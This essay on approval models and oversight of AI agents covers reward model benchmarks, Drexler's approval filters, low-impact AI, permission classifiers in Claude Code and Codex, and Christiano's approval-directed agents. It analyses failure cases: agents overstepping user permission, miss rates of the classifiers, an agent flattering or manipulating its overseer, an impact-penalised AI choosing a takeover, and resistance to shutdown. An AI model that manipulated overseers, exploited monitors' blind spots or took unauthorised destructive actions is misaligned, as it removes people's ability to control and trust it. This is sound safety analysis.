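Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025), in *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, wrote ten rubrics for scoring answers on qualities like truthfulness, clarity, harmlessness and creativity. Their truthfulness judge scores an answer from 0 to 4, and an answer with even one demonstrably false central claim can score at most 0.9. The judge is instructed to ignore tone and usefulness, because other judges cover them.

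The weakness is that a rubric records what its writers think people care about. If they forget dignity, for example, the judge may not mark down a plan that humiliates patients. Sprejer and colleagues also cite studies in which small wording changes that didn't affect the meaning changed a judge's scores, and in which reordering the options reversed its preference.

Their own experiment tested whether a combination of judges predicts preferences better than one judge. They had all ten judges score each of 2,000 answers, then trained a small model to predict the overall rating from the ten scores. They measured success by R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

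| Method | R² |
|---|---|
| Best single judge | 0.35 |
| Simple average of ten judges | 0.50 |
| Trained combination of ten judges | 0.58 |

The trained combination also lost less accuracy than the simple average when the researchers distorted the judges' scores, for instance by making some judges too generous. The simple average lost up to 40% of its R².

This is decent evidence about how to combine judges but weak evidence about predicting people, because all the ratings came from a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Language models may predict each other's opinions more easily than people's. Sprejer and colleagues acknowledge this circularity and propose checking the method against human ratings.

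The harmlessness judge was among those that contributed least to the trained combination, perhaps because few of the 2,000 answers were harmful and using its scores helped little. This is worrying for a model that is supposed to give warnings, because a combination trained on ordinary cases could give almost no weight to the one judge that would detect a dangerous plan.

### Accuracy on everyday behaviour

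The best results for anything close to Drexler's idea come from predicting how people judge everyday manners. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 555 combinations of 37 behaviours and 15 situations, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview. Americans had rated how appropriate each one was from 0 to 9, with about 40 ratings per case, and the models had to estimate the average rating.

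GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, missed the average rating by 0.68 points on a typical case, which was closer than any of the 555 participants came with their own ratings. In a repeat of the test in August 2025, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro came closer to the average than 96% to 99% of the participants, even with their estimates rounded to whole numbers, as the participants' ratings had to be.

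The comparison favors the models, because they estimated a group's average rating while the participants gave their own opinions. Someone who doesn't mind singing on buses may know that most people do mind it, but would still be counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that a rating of appropriateness is largely a person's estimate of a shared norm. That seems reasonable for belching in church, but it would be less convincing for the interpreters, where people know that opinions are divided. A fairer test, which the researchers suggest for future work, would ask people to estimate the average too.

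Some errors were large. People rated reading in class as very appropriate, at 7.9 on average, but Claude Sonnet 4 predicted about 2. All four models rated mumbling at the cinema far too low. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models treat mumbling as bad in general and don't account for it being the polite way to talk during a film. The models also overrated kissing at the cinema, possibly because books and films contain so much of it. If so, this is an example of the skew in Drexler's proposed training data.

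Three of the four models rated reading in church much lower than people did, probably because people thought of hymns and scripture while the models' ratings reflected reading a private book. If so, the models may have been right about private reading. An approval model rates a description, so a short or ambiguous description can produce a wrong prediction even when the model has learned the norm.

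The models tended to make the same mistakes. Across all 555 cases, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, depending on the pair, where 0 would mean unrelated errors. Averaging several models' predictions will therefore remove only some of the error, even if the models come from competing companies.

### Accuracy across populations

All the ratings in that study came from the United States, and the evidence from elsewhere is less encouraging. Much of it uses the Moral Machine, a large online study that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, larger models agree well with average human preferences but exaggerate them. Where people lean one way, the models choose that way almost every time. An approval model with this bias would predict near-unanimous agreement on questions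 where a large minority disagrees. The overview adds that the models agree well with people when questions are asked in some languages and poorly in others.

Dilemmas about self-driving cars are an unusual sample of moral questions, so it helps to look at others. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) used dilemmas that native speakers of each language had judged, along with those speakers' answers to a questionnaire about their moral values. The link between the speakers' values and the models' decisions was sparse and inconsistent. The wording of a dilemma also shifted the models' judgements, and the shifts varied by language.

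Opinion surveys offer another check. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model a statement about a practice in a particular country and compares the probabilities it assigns to endings such as "always justifiable" and "never justifiable". It then correlates the results with what people in that country told the World Values Survey or the Pew Research Center. A developer could use this method to find out in which countries an approval model is reliable before anyone there depends on it. On present evidence, a hospital in Ohio could put some trust in a general language model's predictions of what people find acceptable, but a hospital in Osaka would have to test them first.

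### Accuracy of reward models

Researchers have tested reward models far more than broad models of approval, mostly on chatbot answers. *DualEval* (2026) reports how often two reward models picked the answer that a person had preferred, excluding ties. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Subject | Pairs | Proprietary reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 74% | 57% |
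| Mathematics | 120 | 88% | 71% |
| Miscellaneous | 200 | 72% | 66% |
| Generic | 376 | 74% | 60% |

Whether 74% is good depends on how often people agree with each other. Votes like these usually come from one user per pair, so nobody knows how many others would have made the same choice. If people tend to split three to one, 74% is about as high as a model can get. The public model's 57% on coding is poor, and with 195 pairs it is barely distinguishable from guessing.

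Scores are highest in mathematics, presumably because people tend to vote for right answers, so some benchmarks check correctness instead of using human votes. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 100 models on 1,865 prompts. In most of the test, a model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%.

The best of the trained reward models averaged 84%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model acting as a judge, averaged 80%. Gemini scored higher on mathematics (90% to 78%) but lower on deliberately misleading cases (81% to 98%). The researchers made these cases by slightly altering a question, collecting fluent answers to the altered version, and presenting them as answers to the original.

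Malik and colleagues also included questions with many correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A good model should score every correct answer above every wrong one without scoring red much higher than green. These questions partly test whether a model can detect when people are indifferent between answers, but not when they are divided.

Scores from different benchmarks can give very different impressions of the same model. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2, a widely tested reward model, appears in both *WildReward* and *RewardBench 2*:

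| Test | What the model has to do | Guessing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Pick the better of two answers | 50% | 94% |
| RewardBench 2 | Mostly, pick the good answer out of four | 25% | 75% |
| RM-Bench, easy | Pick the better of two when style favours it | 50% | 89% |
| RM-Bench, hard | Pick the better of two when style favours the worse one | 50% | 42% |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations, human part | Pick the answer that people preferred | 50% | 64% |

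On the hard part of RM-Bench, the model did worse than random guessing. According to *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026), tests like this are meant to check whether a model can find the better answer despite interference from length, formatting and style. The model evidently relied a good deal on style. Its 64% score for human preference is also far below the 94% a reader would see by looking only at the oldest benchmark.

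Zhang and colleagues tested the same model on MultiPref. When raters agreed on a winner, the model gave the response it scored higher an average 84% chance of being preferred. When most raters called the pair a tie, the average was still 76%. A user can therefore learn little from the model's confidence about whether people have a preference at all.

Models predict what one person wants somewhat less accurately than their results on group averages would suggest. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored below 76% in every area. Disagreement between raters can't explain much of that shortfall, because the benchmark's estimate of the best possible score was close to perfect. Larger models weren't reliably better either. A reward model with 7 billion parameters outscored a 20-billion-parameter model from the same family in all three areas. Sprejer and colleagues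 saw a similar pattern with their simulated characters. Their combined judges reached an R² of 0.70 when predicting the average of all 14 characters, but 0.58 when each rating came from one character picked at random.

These models predict averages best, which suits the hospital, since its managers mostly want to know how a whole town would react. But all of these tests use short everyday scenes, stock dilemmas or chatbot answers. A hospital plan has more parts, affects people unequally and may be unlike anything in the training data. The closest tests of that use cases designed to mislead the model, and their results range from 98% to worse than chance.

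Accuracy on a fixed test is also a poor predictor of how well a model works once another system trains against it. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top reward models of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training.

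## Using predicted approval to rule out plans, fill in defaults and decide when to ask

Most problems with reward models arise when another system trains on their scores. Drexler describes several uses that avoid this. In each, the larger system has some other aim, such as lower costs, and the approval model's predictions inform the system's choices or rule out some of its plans.

### One plan from proposal to decision

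Suppose the hospital's planner proposes closing the telephone booking line and moving all appointments to an app, which would save $300,000 a year. A forecasting system estimates that the change would cause about one in fifteen patients, mostly people over 75, to miss at least one appointment in the first year. The approval model takes the plan and the forecast as input and predicts that 70% of people in the town would object.

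The managers have set two thresholds. The system drops a plan if the model predicts that more than 90% of people would object, goes ahead if the figure is below 5%, and asks a manager about anything in between. So this plan goes to a manager, who reads the forecast and decides to keep the telephone line for patients over 75. The revised plan saves $200,000, and it goes ahead because the model now predicts that only 4% of people would object.

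If the forecast had left out the missed appointments, the predicted objection might have been 3%, and the original plan would have gone ahead without anyone looking at it. Drexler also wants systems that search each proposal for risks and possible failures, and monitoring once a plan is in use. At the hospital, monitoring would mean counting missed appointments every month.

A planner could also submit hundreds of rewordings of a plan until one scored below 5%. It would then be searching for whatever the model rates well, which is riskier than having the model check one or two plans.

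### Filling in what people leave unsaid

A manager who asks for a new discharge letter won't think to add that the envelope shouldn't show the diagnosis. Drexler proposes that approval models supply *priors* for such cases, meaning assumptions that a system starts from and revises when it learns more. Based on priors about what people approve and disapprove of, the system would include standard useful features, such as a number to call with questions, and keep the diagnosis off the envelope. It could then ask the manager about the remaining choices and explain the options.

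People can override a wrong default with an explicit instruction, but they rarely notice defaults. A general model that learned mostly from American judgements could fill in American assumptions for a hospital in Osaka, and the staff might not find out until patients complained. The system could reduce this risk by showing the manager a short list of its assumptions before it starts work.

### Hard and soft constraints

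Drexler would also use models of disapproval to suggest constraints on a system or impose them directly. A hard constraint rules out a plan whatever its benefits, while a soft constraint counts against a plan but can be outweighed. The hospital might use a hard constraint to rule out consent discussions without an interpreter, and a soft one to subtract $5,000 from a plan's savings for each extra day patients wait for physiotherapy.

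If the model only suggests constraints, the managers can correct the list and turn it into fixed rules, but the rules will cover only what somebody thought of. If the model imposes constraints itself, it can judge plans that such rules would miss, but nobody checks its individual judgements.

### Low-impact AI

Drexler connects soft constraints with Stuart Armstrong's work on AI that avoids important side effects. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, start from the problem that nobody can list everything a powerful AI should avoid doing. They propose giving it a simple goal and a penalty for changing the world, so that it maximises

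U = u − μR

Here u scores progress on the goal, R measures the AI's impact, and μ (mu) sets how heavily that impact counts. They want u to have an upper limit that the AI can approach fairly easily and R to have no upper limit, so that no amount of progress can outweigh an enormous impact.

To measure impact, they compare the world with the AI running to a world in which it was never successfully switched on. The two will always differ in countless trivial ways, such as the positions of atoms, so R has to measure only the differences that matter. One proposal describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, including the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, and penalises the AI for shifting their probabilities. Another takes a large set of utility functions that together cover whatever people might care about, and checks that switching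 on the AI makes little difference to the expected value of any of them.

An approval model could help with the second proposal because, as Drexler points out, a model of what people approve of implies a model of what they consider significant. Developers could then penalise the AI for its effects on patients but not for its effects on dust in the corridors.

Choosing μ is the hard part. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a value so high that the AI does nothing, then lowering it until the AI does something useful. They warn that the AI may go straight from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. Suppose joint drug buying scores 0.1 for savings and 0.1 for impact, while taking over the purchasing of every hospital in the state scores 0.9 and 0.8. At μ = 1.2 both plans score below zero, so the AI does nothing. At μ = 1.1 the takeover scores 0.02 and joint buying scores −0.01,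 so the AI chooses the takeover, and no other value of μ would make it choose joint buying.

The limit on u would solve this particular case. If savings counted only up to a target that joint buying already met, both plans would have the same u, and the AI would prefer the one with less impact. Another problem is that almost anything a famous AI does might get reported and discussed, and so have a large impact by some measure. Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting chosen effects from the penalty, such as the content of the AI's message to its users, but then the penalty does nothing to make that message safe.

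If R comes from an approval model, an AI that maximises U also has a reason to find the model's blind spots, so this use is riskier than simply filtering a few plans.

Armstrong and Levinstein also note that many low-impact AIs could have a large impact together. A filter that evaluates plans one at a time has the same weakness. Twenty small cuts, each of which only 4% of people would object to, could add up to a hospital that most of the town dislikes. The managers could guard against this by using the approval model every few months to evaluate all the changes together.

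### Concern and approval

If a baby formula company offered to pay for a new maternity ward on the condition that the hospital name the ward after it, an approval model might be unable to predict with much confidence whether the town would accept this. It could still predict fairly confidently that people would care, whereas almost nobody would care if the hospital changed its printer paper supplier.

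Drexler expects an imperfect model of approval to contain a more reliable model of concern. He suggests that a system should ask a person when it expects concern but is uncertain about approval, so that it gets advice without asking constantly. In medical research, he would have some systems describe each proposal by its likely consequences for people, and use models of concern to direct scarce human attention to the proposals that need it. The answers can also become training data, so if many hospitals use the same system, one manager's answer about naming wards can improve its judgement at all of them.

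Concern may be easier to predict than approval, though Drexler offers no evidence for this, because the topic alone (babies, money, a company's name) is often enough to predict concern, while approval depends on the details and on whom one asks. Concern is also broader than harm, which some guardrails predict instead, because people care about many things that hurt nobody. Existing reward models probably wouldn't predict concern well, since they can strongly favor one option even when raters see a tie, so developers would need to train a model of concern on people's answers about whether they care.

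### How many cases people would have to review

Even an accurate filter produces mostly false alarms when bad plans are rare. Suppose the hospital's systems propose 10,000 actions in a year, and people would disapprove of 100 of them. The approval model catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900. It therefore catches 90 bad actions, misses 10 and raises 495 false alarms.

People then review 585 cases instead of 10,000, about 94% fewer. They would disapprove of only 90 of the 585, or 15%, because harmless actions are so common that the 5% flagged by mistake far outnumber the bad ones. If people would disapprove of only 10 actions in 10,000, fewer than 2% of the flagged actions would be bad.

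The 10 missed actions are among 9,415 that went ahead without review. The managers could check a random sample, but a sample of 500 would have only about a 40% chance of including any of the 10. A hospital could therefore run the filter for a long time without learning how much it misses.

### When a question is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that people would disapprove of an action, L the loss if they would, and c the cost of asking someone first. If the system acts without asking, its expected loss is p × L. If it asks, and the person always gives the right answer, the loss is just c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

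p × L > c

Suppose p is 0.02 and c is 1. If L is 100, acting has an expected loss of 2, so the system should ask. If L is 20, the expected loss is 0.4, so it should act. The threshold for p is c/L, which is 1% in the first case and 5% in the second. The hospital's fixed 5% threshold would suit only plans with stakes similar to the second case.

Dropping the plan is sometimes better than acting or asking. If the action with L = 100 is worth only 0.5 to the hospital, the expected loss from acting is too large, and asking would lose the hospital more than the 0.5 it could gain from the action.

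The approval model estimates p but not L, which has to come from the forecast or from people. Its estimate of p can also be wrong, because language models tend to exaggerate majority opinion. A model might report a 1% chance of disapproval when the real chance is 6%. With L at 30 and c at 1, the system would calculate an expected loss of 0.3 and act, when the true expected loss is 1.8 and it should have asked.

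OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a rougher rule of this kind for Codex, the company's AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a computer. A separate AI agent can approve low-risk actions by itself, but high-risk ones only when the user has given enough authorisation.

### Permission checks for coding agents

Coding agents are currently the best place to see these uses in practice, because they propose thousands of actions and their developers have published error rates. The AI company Anthropic originally had its coding agent, Claude Code, ask users before it ran commands or changed files. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. In early 2026 the company added a mode that passes these decisions to a classifier, a model that sorts cases into categories, here "allow" and "block".

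The classifier has a narrower task than Drexler's approval model. It judges whether one user has authorised an action, using more than twenty written rules about what to block, and doesn't predict how other people would react. Read-only actions and edits inside the user's project go ahead without a check. For everything else, a language model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands. A fast first stage answers yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt. A second stage reasons step by step about whatever the first one flagged.

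If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person takes over the decisions. In one example from Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, though it might have belonged to someone else.

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary work, and on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of the ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager ones. Both stages together wrongly flagged only 0.4% but missed 17%. Here is what those rates would mean for 10,000 actions of which 100 are bad:

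| Filter | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital's approval model | 90 | 10 | 495 | 15% |
| Claude Code, first stage only | 93 | 7 | 842 | 10% |
| Claude Code, both stages | 83 | 17 | 40 | 68% |

The second stage removes about 800 false alarms and lets through ten more bad actions. By the cost-of-asking rule, this trade is worthwhile if a missed bad action is less than about 80 times as harmful as a false alarm. A false alarm in Claude Code usually leads to just one retry, which is a reason for more caution. But with the first stage alone, a long session would reach the twenty-block limit after about 235 checked actions, and the user would have to approve commands by hand again.

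The 17% miss rate comes from only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a significantly higher rate than Anthropic had reported.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as approved by the user. In one case, a user had asked the agent to "clean up" some proposed changes to a program, and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. This is some evidence for Drexler's view that concern is easier to predict than approval. It also suggests that the system should have asked the user in those cases. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

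The classifier missed fewer dangerous actions when Anthropic gave it only the agent's commands, without the user's messages, but it also blocked actions that users had clearly asked for.

OpenAI built a similar system for Codex. The agent can act freely inside a sandbox but must request permission for anything outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a separate agent that decides on these requests in place of the user. In the paper's illustration from use inside OpenAI, 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

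Trębacz and colleagues say they separated the reviewer from the main agent because developers optimise that agent to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat a permission check as an obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether one action should run, so developers can evaluate and improve it separately. This is close to Drexler's argument for bounded components.

The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions that researchers constructed as tests and approved 99.1% of real requests. The second figure is less informative than it looks because users had approved those requests themselves, and some may have done so without reading them. OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, warns that the feature does not guarantee security and that it reviews only requests to act outside the sandbox, so harmful actions inside the sandbox never reach the reviewer.

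Both companies have also added something like Drexler's hard constraints. OpenAI lets a user approve one retry of a denied action, but the reviewer can deny it again if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial. Claude Code's classifier should never approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination, so users who want this have to leave automatic mode or run the command themselves.

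### People who approve by habit

Asking a person is useful only if the person pays attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests. This rate alone doesn't show whether they were paying attention, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 3% were bad.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work, and replaced one permission request in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6%, while the classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers had none of their own files at stake, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product, so the gap may be smaller in real work,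 though it would have to shrink a great deal to change the conclusion.

If an inattentive person catches only a fraction r of bad actions, asking them is worthwhile when p × r × L > c. With p = 0.02 and c = 1, an attentive person is worth asking once L is above 50, but for someone who catches 13.6%, L has to be above about 370. At the hospital, managers this inattentive would stop only about 12 of the 90 bad actions that the approval model had correctly flagged.

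Adding a person behind a classifier also helps less than their separate error rates suggest, because they tend to miss the same things. The testers refused 6 (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier let through, compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. A second model may not add much either, since even competing companies' models make some of the same mistakes. Two filters that each miss 10 bad actions in 100 will together miss about 1 if their errors are unrelated and all 10 if their errors are identical.

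Asking people too many questions can lead them to turn off permission checks altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with these checks off. In August 2026 it made the classifier the default for most individual and team accounts, though it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Users behaved quite differently when Claude Code showed them plans for whole tasks, rejecting 39% of them. This suggests that reviewing a few plans is a better use of people's attention than reviewing hundreds of commands. It doesn't prove that users read plans more carefully, since a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command. In Drexler's 2025 layout, people also choose among whole plans.

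## Choosing actions by predicted approval

In all of Drexler's uses of an approval model, the larger system has an aim other than approval, whereas Christiano's approval-directed agent chooses its actions by predicted approval alone.

The fullest account is *Approval directed agents*, a December 2014 essay by Christiano that was copied to the website Arbital. In the essay, an agent named Arthur works for a person named Hugh. Before each action, Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available option if Hugh thought about it for a long time. Arthur then takes the option with the highest expected rating.

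Suppose the hospital uses such an agent to help run a full surgical ward, with a manager as its overseer. It could postpone tomorrow's first operation, ask a nurse whether anyone is ready to go home, or discharge the patient who has been there longest. It predicts that the manager would rate these options 0.6, 0.9 and 0.1, so it asks the nurse. When the nurse answers, the agent has new options and predicts the manager's ratings again. It has no target for the number of free beds. If its actions together run the ward sensibly, that is because the manager would consider the consequences of each action when rating it.

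The agent predicts how the manager would rate these actions, so she doesn't rate them herself. One person can therefore oversee many agents at once, which in Christiano's view is often the whole point of automation.

### Judging actions instead of outcomes

An agent that pursues a goal needs a utility function, U, to score outcomes. Christiano's follow-up essay on Arbital, *Abstract approval-direction*, compares U with V(a), how good the overseer would consider action a on reflection. Christiano thinks V is far easier to define, because a person scoring an action needs to know only what the agent knows. Scoring outcomes for a very capable agent might require evaluating whole futures lasting billions of years, in worlds as strange to us as ours would be to the first farmers.

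His example is an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. The overseer has to work out which box is more likely to contain the diamond, given the agent's evidence and the time it has to think, but she doesn't have to find out where the diamond is.

Suppose the evidence makes box A 70% likely to be the better box. An overseer with that evidence rates A above B, so the agent picks A. If she has also looked inside the boxes, the agent doesn't know what she saw but expects a 70% chance that she favours A, so it still picks A. But if she lacks the evidence and thinks either box is equally likely to be better, she has no reason to rate A higher, so the agent's evidence doesn't affect its choice.

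The overseer therefore has to know at least as much as the agent about the decision at hand. This is easier than knowing the value of every possible future, but still difficult. For example, an agent that has read every medical journal knows a great deal about the ward's patients that the manager does not. Christiano considers it a key open question whether AI assistants could help people understand everything their AI systems understand.

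### The limit set by the weaker of the two

An approval-directed agent takes an action only if it looks good to both the agent and the overseer. Christiano concludes that the weaker of the two limits the quality of the agent's decisions. A chess program that worked this way would choose moves its overseer thought were good, which is not an effective way to win.

He gives several reasons why someone might still want such an agent. Because the rating is hypothetical, the overseer can spend days on a decision that the agent has to make in a second, with the help of assistants, powerful computers and hindsight. She can also judge much smaller steps. She could rate the chess program's choices about which lines of play to examine next instead of its moves, and a program that makes billions of such choices well could play far better than she does.

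Branwen objected that waiting for human overseers slows everything down. Christiano's design removes the wait but still depends on what the overseer can understand. In a later essay on Arbital, he writes that all such designs share this drawback, because they have only as much foresight as their users. He adds that it is also, in some sense, what makes them robust. If people can't understand how an action would help them, the agent doesn't take it. He thinks the overseer only needs to be "within striking distance" of the agent, perhaps taking a few days to evaluate a decision that the agent makes in seconds.

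This approach suits the ward fairly well, since a competent manager could judge most decisions given an afternoon. It suits medical research badly, because nobody can say even after a few days whether an unfamiliar line of research will lead to a drug.

### Rating a risky action

How the overseer gives ratings also matters. Christiano gives the example of an agent deciding whether to drive across a bridge that has a 1% chance of collapsing. The agent believes its overseer knows for certain whether the bridge will hold.

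Suppose the overseer gives a rating of 1 to whichever action is actually best and 0 to everything else. Crossing is best if the bridge holds, so its expected rating is 0.99. A detour is best only if the bridge would collapse, so its expected rating is 0.01. The agent drives across, accepting a 1% chance of disaster to save a few minutes.

Christiano suggests two remedies. The overseer can make the ratings reflect how good or bad each result would be, for instance by giving a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a collapse 0. She can also rate the decision on what the agent knew at the time, giving crossing a high rating only if the agent knew the bridge was safe.

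| How the overseer rates | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for whatever is actually best, 0 otherwise | 0.99 | 0.01 | Cross |
| 1 for a safe crossing, 0.999 for the detour, 0 for a collapse | 0.99 | 0.999 | Detour |
| 1 for the best decision given the 1% risk, 0 otherwise | 0 | 1 | Detour |

The 0.999 in the second row means the detour is rated a thousandth as bad as a collapse. With those ratings, the agent should cross only if the chance of collapse is below 0.1%.

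The all-or-nothing ratings did no harm with the two boxes because picking the wrong box was equally bad either way, but they fail on the bridge because one mistake is much worse than the other. Christiano lists hindsight among the overseer's advantages, but it causes the problem here because the agent has to guess what she already knows.

He recommends using both remedies, which work better if the overseer understands what the agent was thinking and which possibilities it considered. In high-stakes cases he would also have her give the best rating to stopping and asking the real overseer, even when the agent already knows what she wants. The agent will then also ask when it is wrong about what she wants.

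### What happens when the agent is wrong

Christiano claims that approval-directed agents fail gracefully. Suppose Hugh is apathetic and evaluates actions superficially. An agent with a badly specified goal might pursue that goal aggressively and hide the problem from him. An approval-directed agent would do careless work, and Hugh would soon notice, unless he had approved of actions that concealed it.

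In the later essay he says the right interpretation of human wishes lies in a large crater of interpretations that are good enough. An agent anywhere in the crater will do things like ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, and these habits will eventually correct its other mistakes. Even a very crude model of people predicts that they wouldn't approve of an action that kills them.

By Christiano's account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, objected that a system learning to predict people might conclude that they approve of whatever maximises expected utility, for some slightly wrong idea of utility. It could then predict approval for an action that kills its users, because that action scores best by that wrong idea of utility. Christiano replied that people would find this prediction comically bad, and he thinks a machine could fairly easily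 notice that it was bad or at least uncertain.

Christiano is probably right about killing the user, but most mistakes that do serious harm are less obvious. He predicted that straightforward misunderstandings would leave an agent inert, but an ordinary misunderstanding of "clean up" by Claude Code's classifier let an agent do something destructive.

He also claims that approval-directed agents make mistakes easier to correct. An AI with a wrong goal may never fix it, since doing so would not serve that goal. An approval-directed agent is not committed to any particular goal, decision theory or view about unlikely events, so when something unforeseen happens it does whatever the overseer would most approve of. It will also look for flaws in its own design if she wants it to.

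The same reasoning applies to shutdown. Researchers call a system *corrigible* if it accepts correction even when it predicts that another action would be better. If the manager tells the ward's agent to switch off, and the agent predicts that it could help more by staying on, it still switches off because it predicts that she would rate obeying higher. Christiano admits that this approach doesn't explain how a reasoner should doubt itself, because it leaves that problem to the overseer.

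Leaving so much to the overseer also has a drawback, because whether the agent stays approval-directed depends on what she would approve of. If a manager would approve of giving the agent a profit target and leaving it alone, the agent has no reason to resist, and the hospital ends up with the kind of agent that Christiano wanted to avoid.

### Actions that sway the overseer

An agent that tries to maximize its overseer's rating might try to change the overseer. Suppose the ward's agent can send the manager a flattering message that would raise all her ratings by 0.2. Before reading it, she would rate sending the message at 0.5 and continuing the work at 0.6. After reading it, those ratings would be 0.7 and 0.8. An agent that maximizes the rating it receives would send the message, because it would get 0.7 for sending it and only 0.6 for continuing the work without sending it.

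Christiano, who gave an example with the same gaps, argues that an approval-directed agent would not do this. The agent compares how the same person, in the same state of mind, would judge each action, and she would rate getting on with the work 0.1 higher whether or not she had read the message.

This breaks down if the message would reverse her preferences, so that she would approve of it only after reading it. The agent's prediction of her approval then depends on whether it expects to send the message, and expecting to send it could cause it to do so. Christiano's fix is to define approval as the rating she would give if the action never happened. In 2018, AI safety researcher Abram Demski put the idea more simply, saying that the overseer's current self should evaluate the plan. A plan to brainwash her would score badly, because she doesn't currently want to be brainwashed.

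That protects the overseer from the effects of an action but not from its description, which she has to read in order to rate it. Christiano concedes that such training would optimise actions so that merely viewing them distorts a person's judgement, and that some researchers consider this fatal to the idea. Predicting her rating doesn't remove the problem. If reading a proposal would manipulate the overseer into rating it 1, an accurate predictor gives it a 1 even though she never sees it.

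The danger grows with the number of options. Suppose one description in a million would sway the manager completely. If the agent compares three options, the chance that at least one would sway the manager is about three in a million. If it compares ten million, it is almost certain to find such a description and will choose it. Ryan Carey, another AI safety researcher, replied to Christiano's crater example that actions close to what people ordinarily do may well be safe, but that an agent searching for the highest score will leave that region.

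Christiano would keep each action small, so that no single action could contain a whole plan for taking control. On the ward, an agent that picks from twenty standard actions has little room to mislead anyone, but one that can write three paragraphs of free text has far more, because it can choose from an enormous number of texts. A harmful plan could still consist of small steps that each look reasonable, but the overseer can then watch the plan unfold and stop it.

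### Following a predictor and learning to please it

Engineers could build an agent like this in two ways. They could train a model to predict the manager's ratings, with a loss that depends only on accuracy, and then write an ordinary program that runs the model on each option and chooses the one with the highest predicted rating. Or they could train the agent by reinforcement learning, with her ratings as the reward.

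Defenders of approval-direction argue that the difference matters a great deal. Training that selects for a high score tends to produce manipulation and resource gathering because they raise the score. The predictor, however, is not selected for giving high ratings. If it overrates early discharge by 0.3, the program will discharge some patients too early. But the program has not been trained to look for more errors of this kind, whereas an agent trained by reinforcement is rewarded each time it happens to find one.

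The argument is sound for a program that chooses among a few options from an independent source. It weakens as the options multiply, because picking the highest of many predictions also selects for errors. It fails if engineers train another system to propose the options and reward it when the program picks one, because that system then learns to propose whatever gets a high prediction. Researchers have measured how badly such training can go wrong. A later method tries to make it safer by adding to each step's reward a person's judgment of how sensible the step is in the long term. David Lindner described this method on the podcast AXRP (2025).

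In 2014, Christiano thought it would be hard to get approval-directed agents from a search that tested many candidates and kept those that behaved well, though he later changed his mind. He expected data on approval to be scarce and engineers to have no control over what went on inside the agent. An agent that won approval in every test also might not keep seeking it elsewhere, much as evolution selected people for having children without making them reliably pursue that aim.

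He later withdrew the conclusion. In notes added to the essay, he wrote that engineers could probably build approval-directed agents by such a search, or by gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting a model's parameters. His main priority became handling this case or identifying the obstacles to it. He still had to address the reasons he gave in 2014, the last of which applies to most of today's language models.

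### Goals inside the predictor

Predicting ratings well requires computation. Arthur might run a calculation because it will help him predict what Hugh thinks, and making that prediction is already a small goal. An agent that appears approval-directed might therefore pursue goals internally.

Christiano proposes making the internal decisions approval-directed too. Arthur would run the calculation because Hugh would rate running it highly, not because it leads to a better prediction. Christiano thinks this could be better than maximising Hugh's approval. Hugh might rate some harmful actions highly because he doesn't understand them, and an agent that maximised his rating would find and take those actions. An agent that took only steps Hugh would approve of, internal ones included, would not search for such actions, because he wouldn't approve of the search.

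On the ward, this would mean rating how the agent arrives at its proposals as well as the proposals themselves. The manager might approve a discharge plan without noticing that its wording hides the number of patients likely to return, but she would disapprove of a step in which the agent compared several wordings to see which hid the number best.

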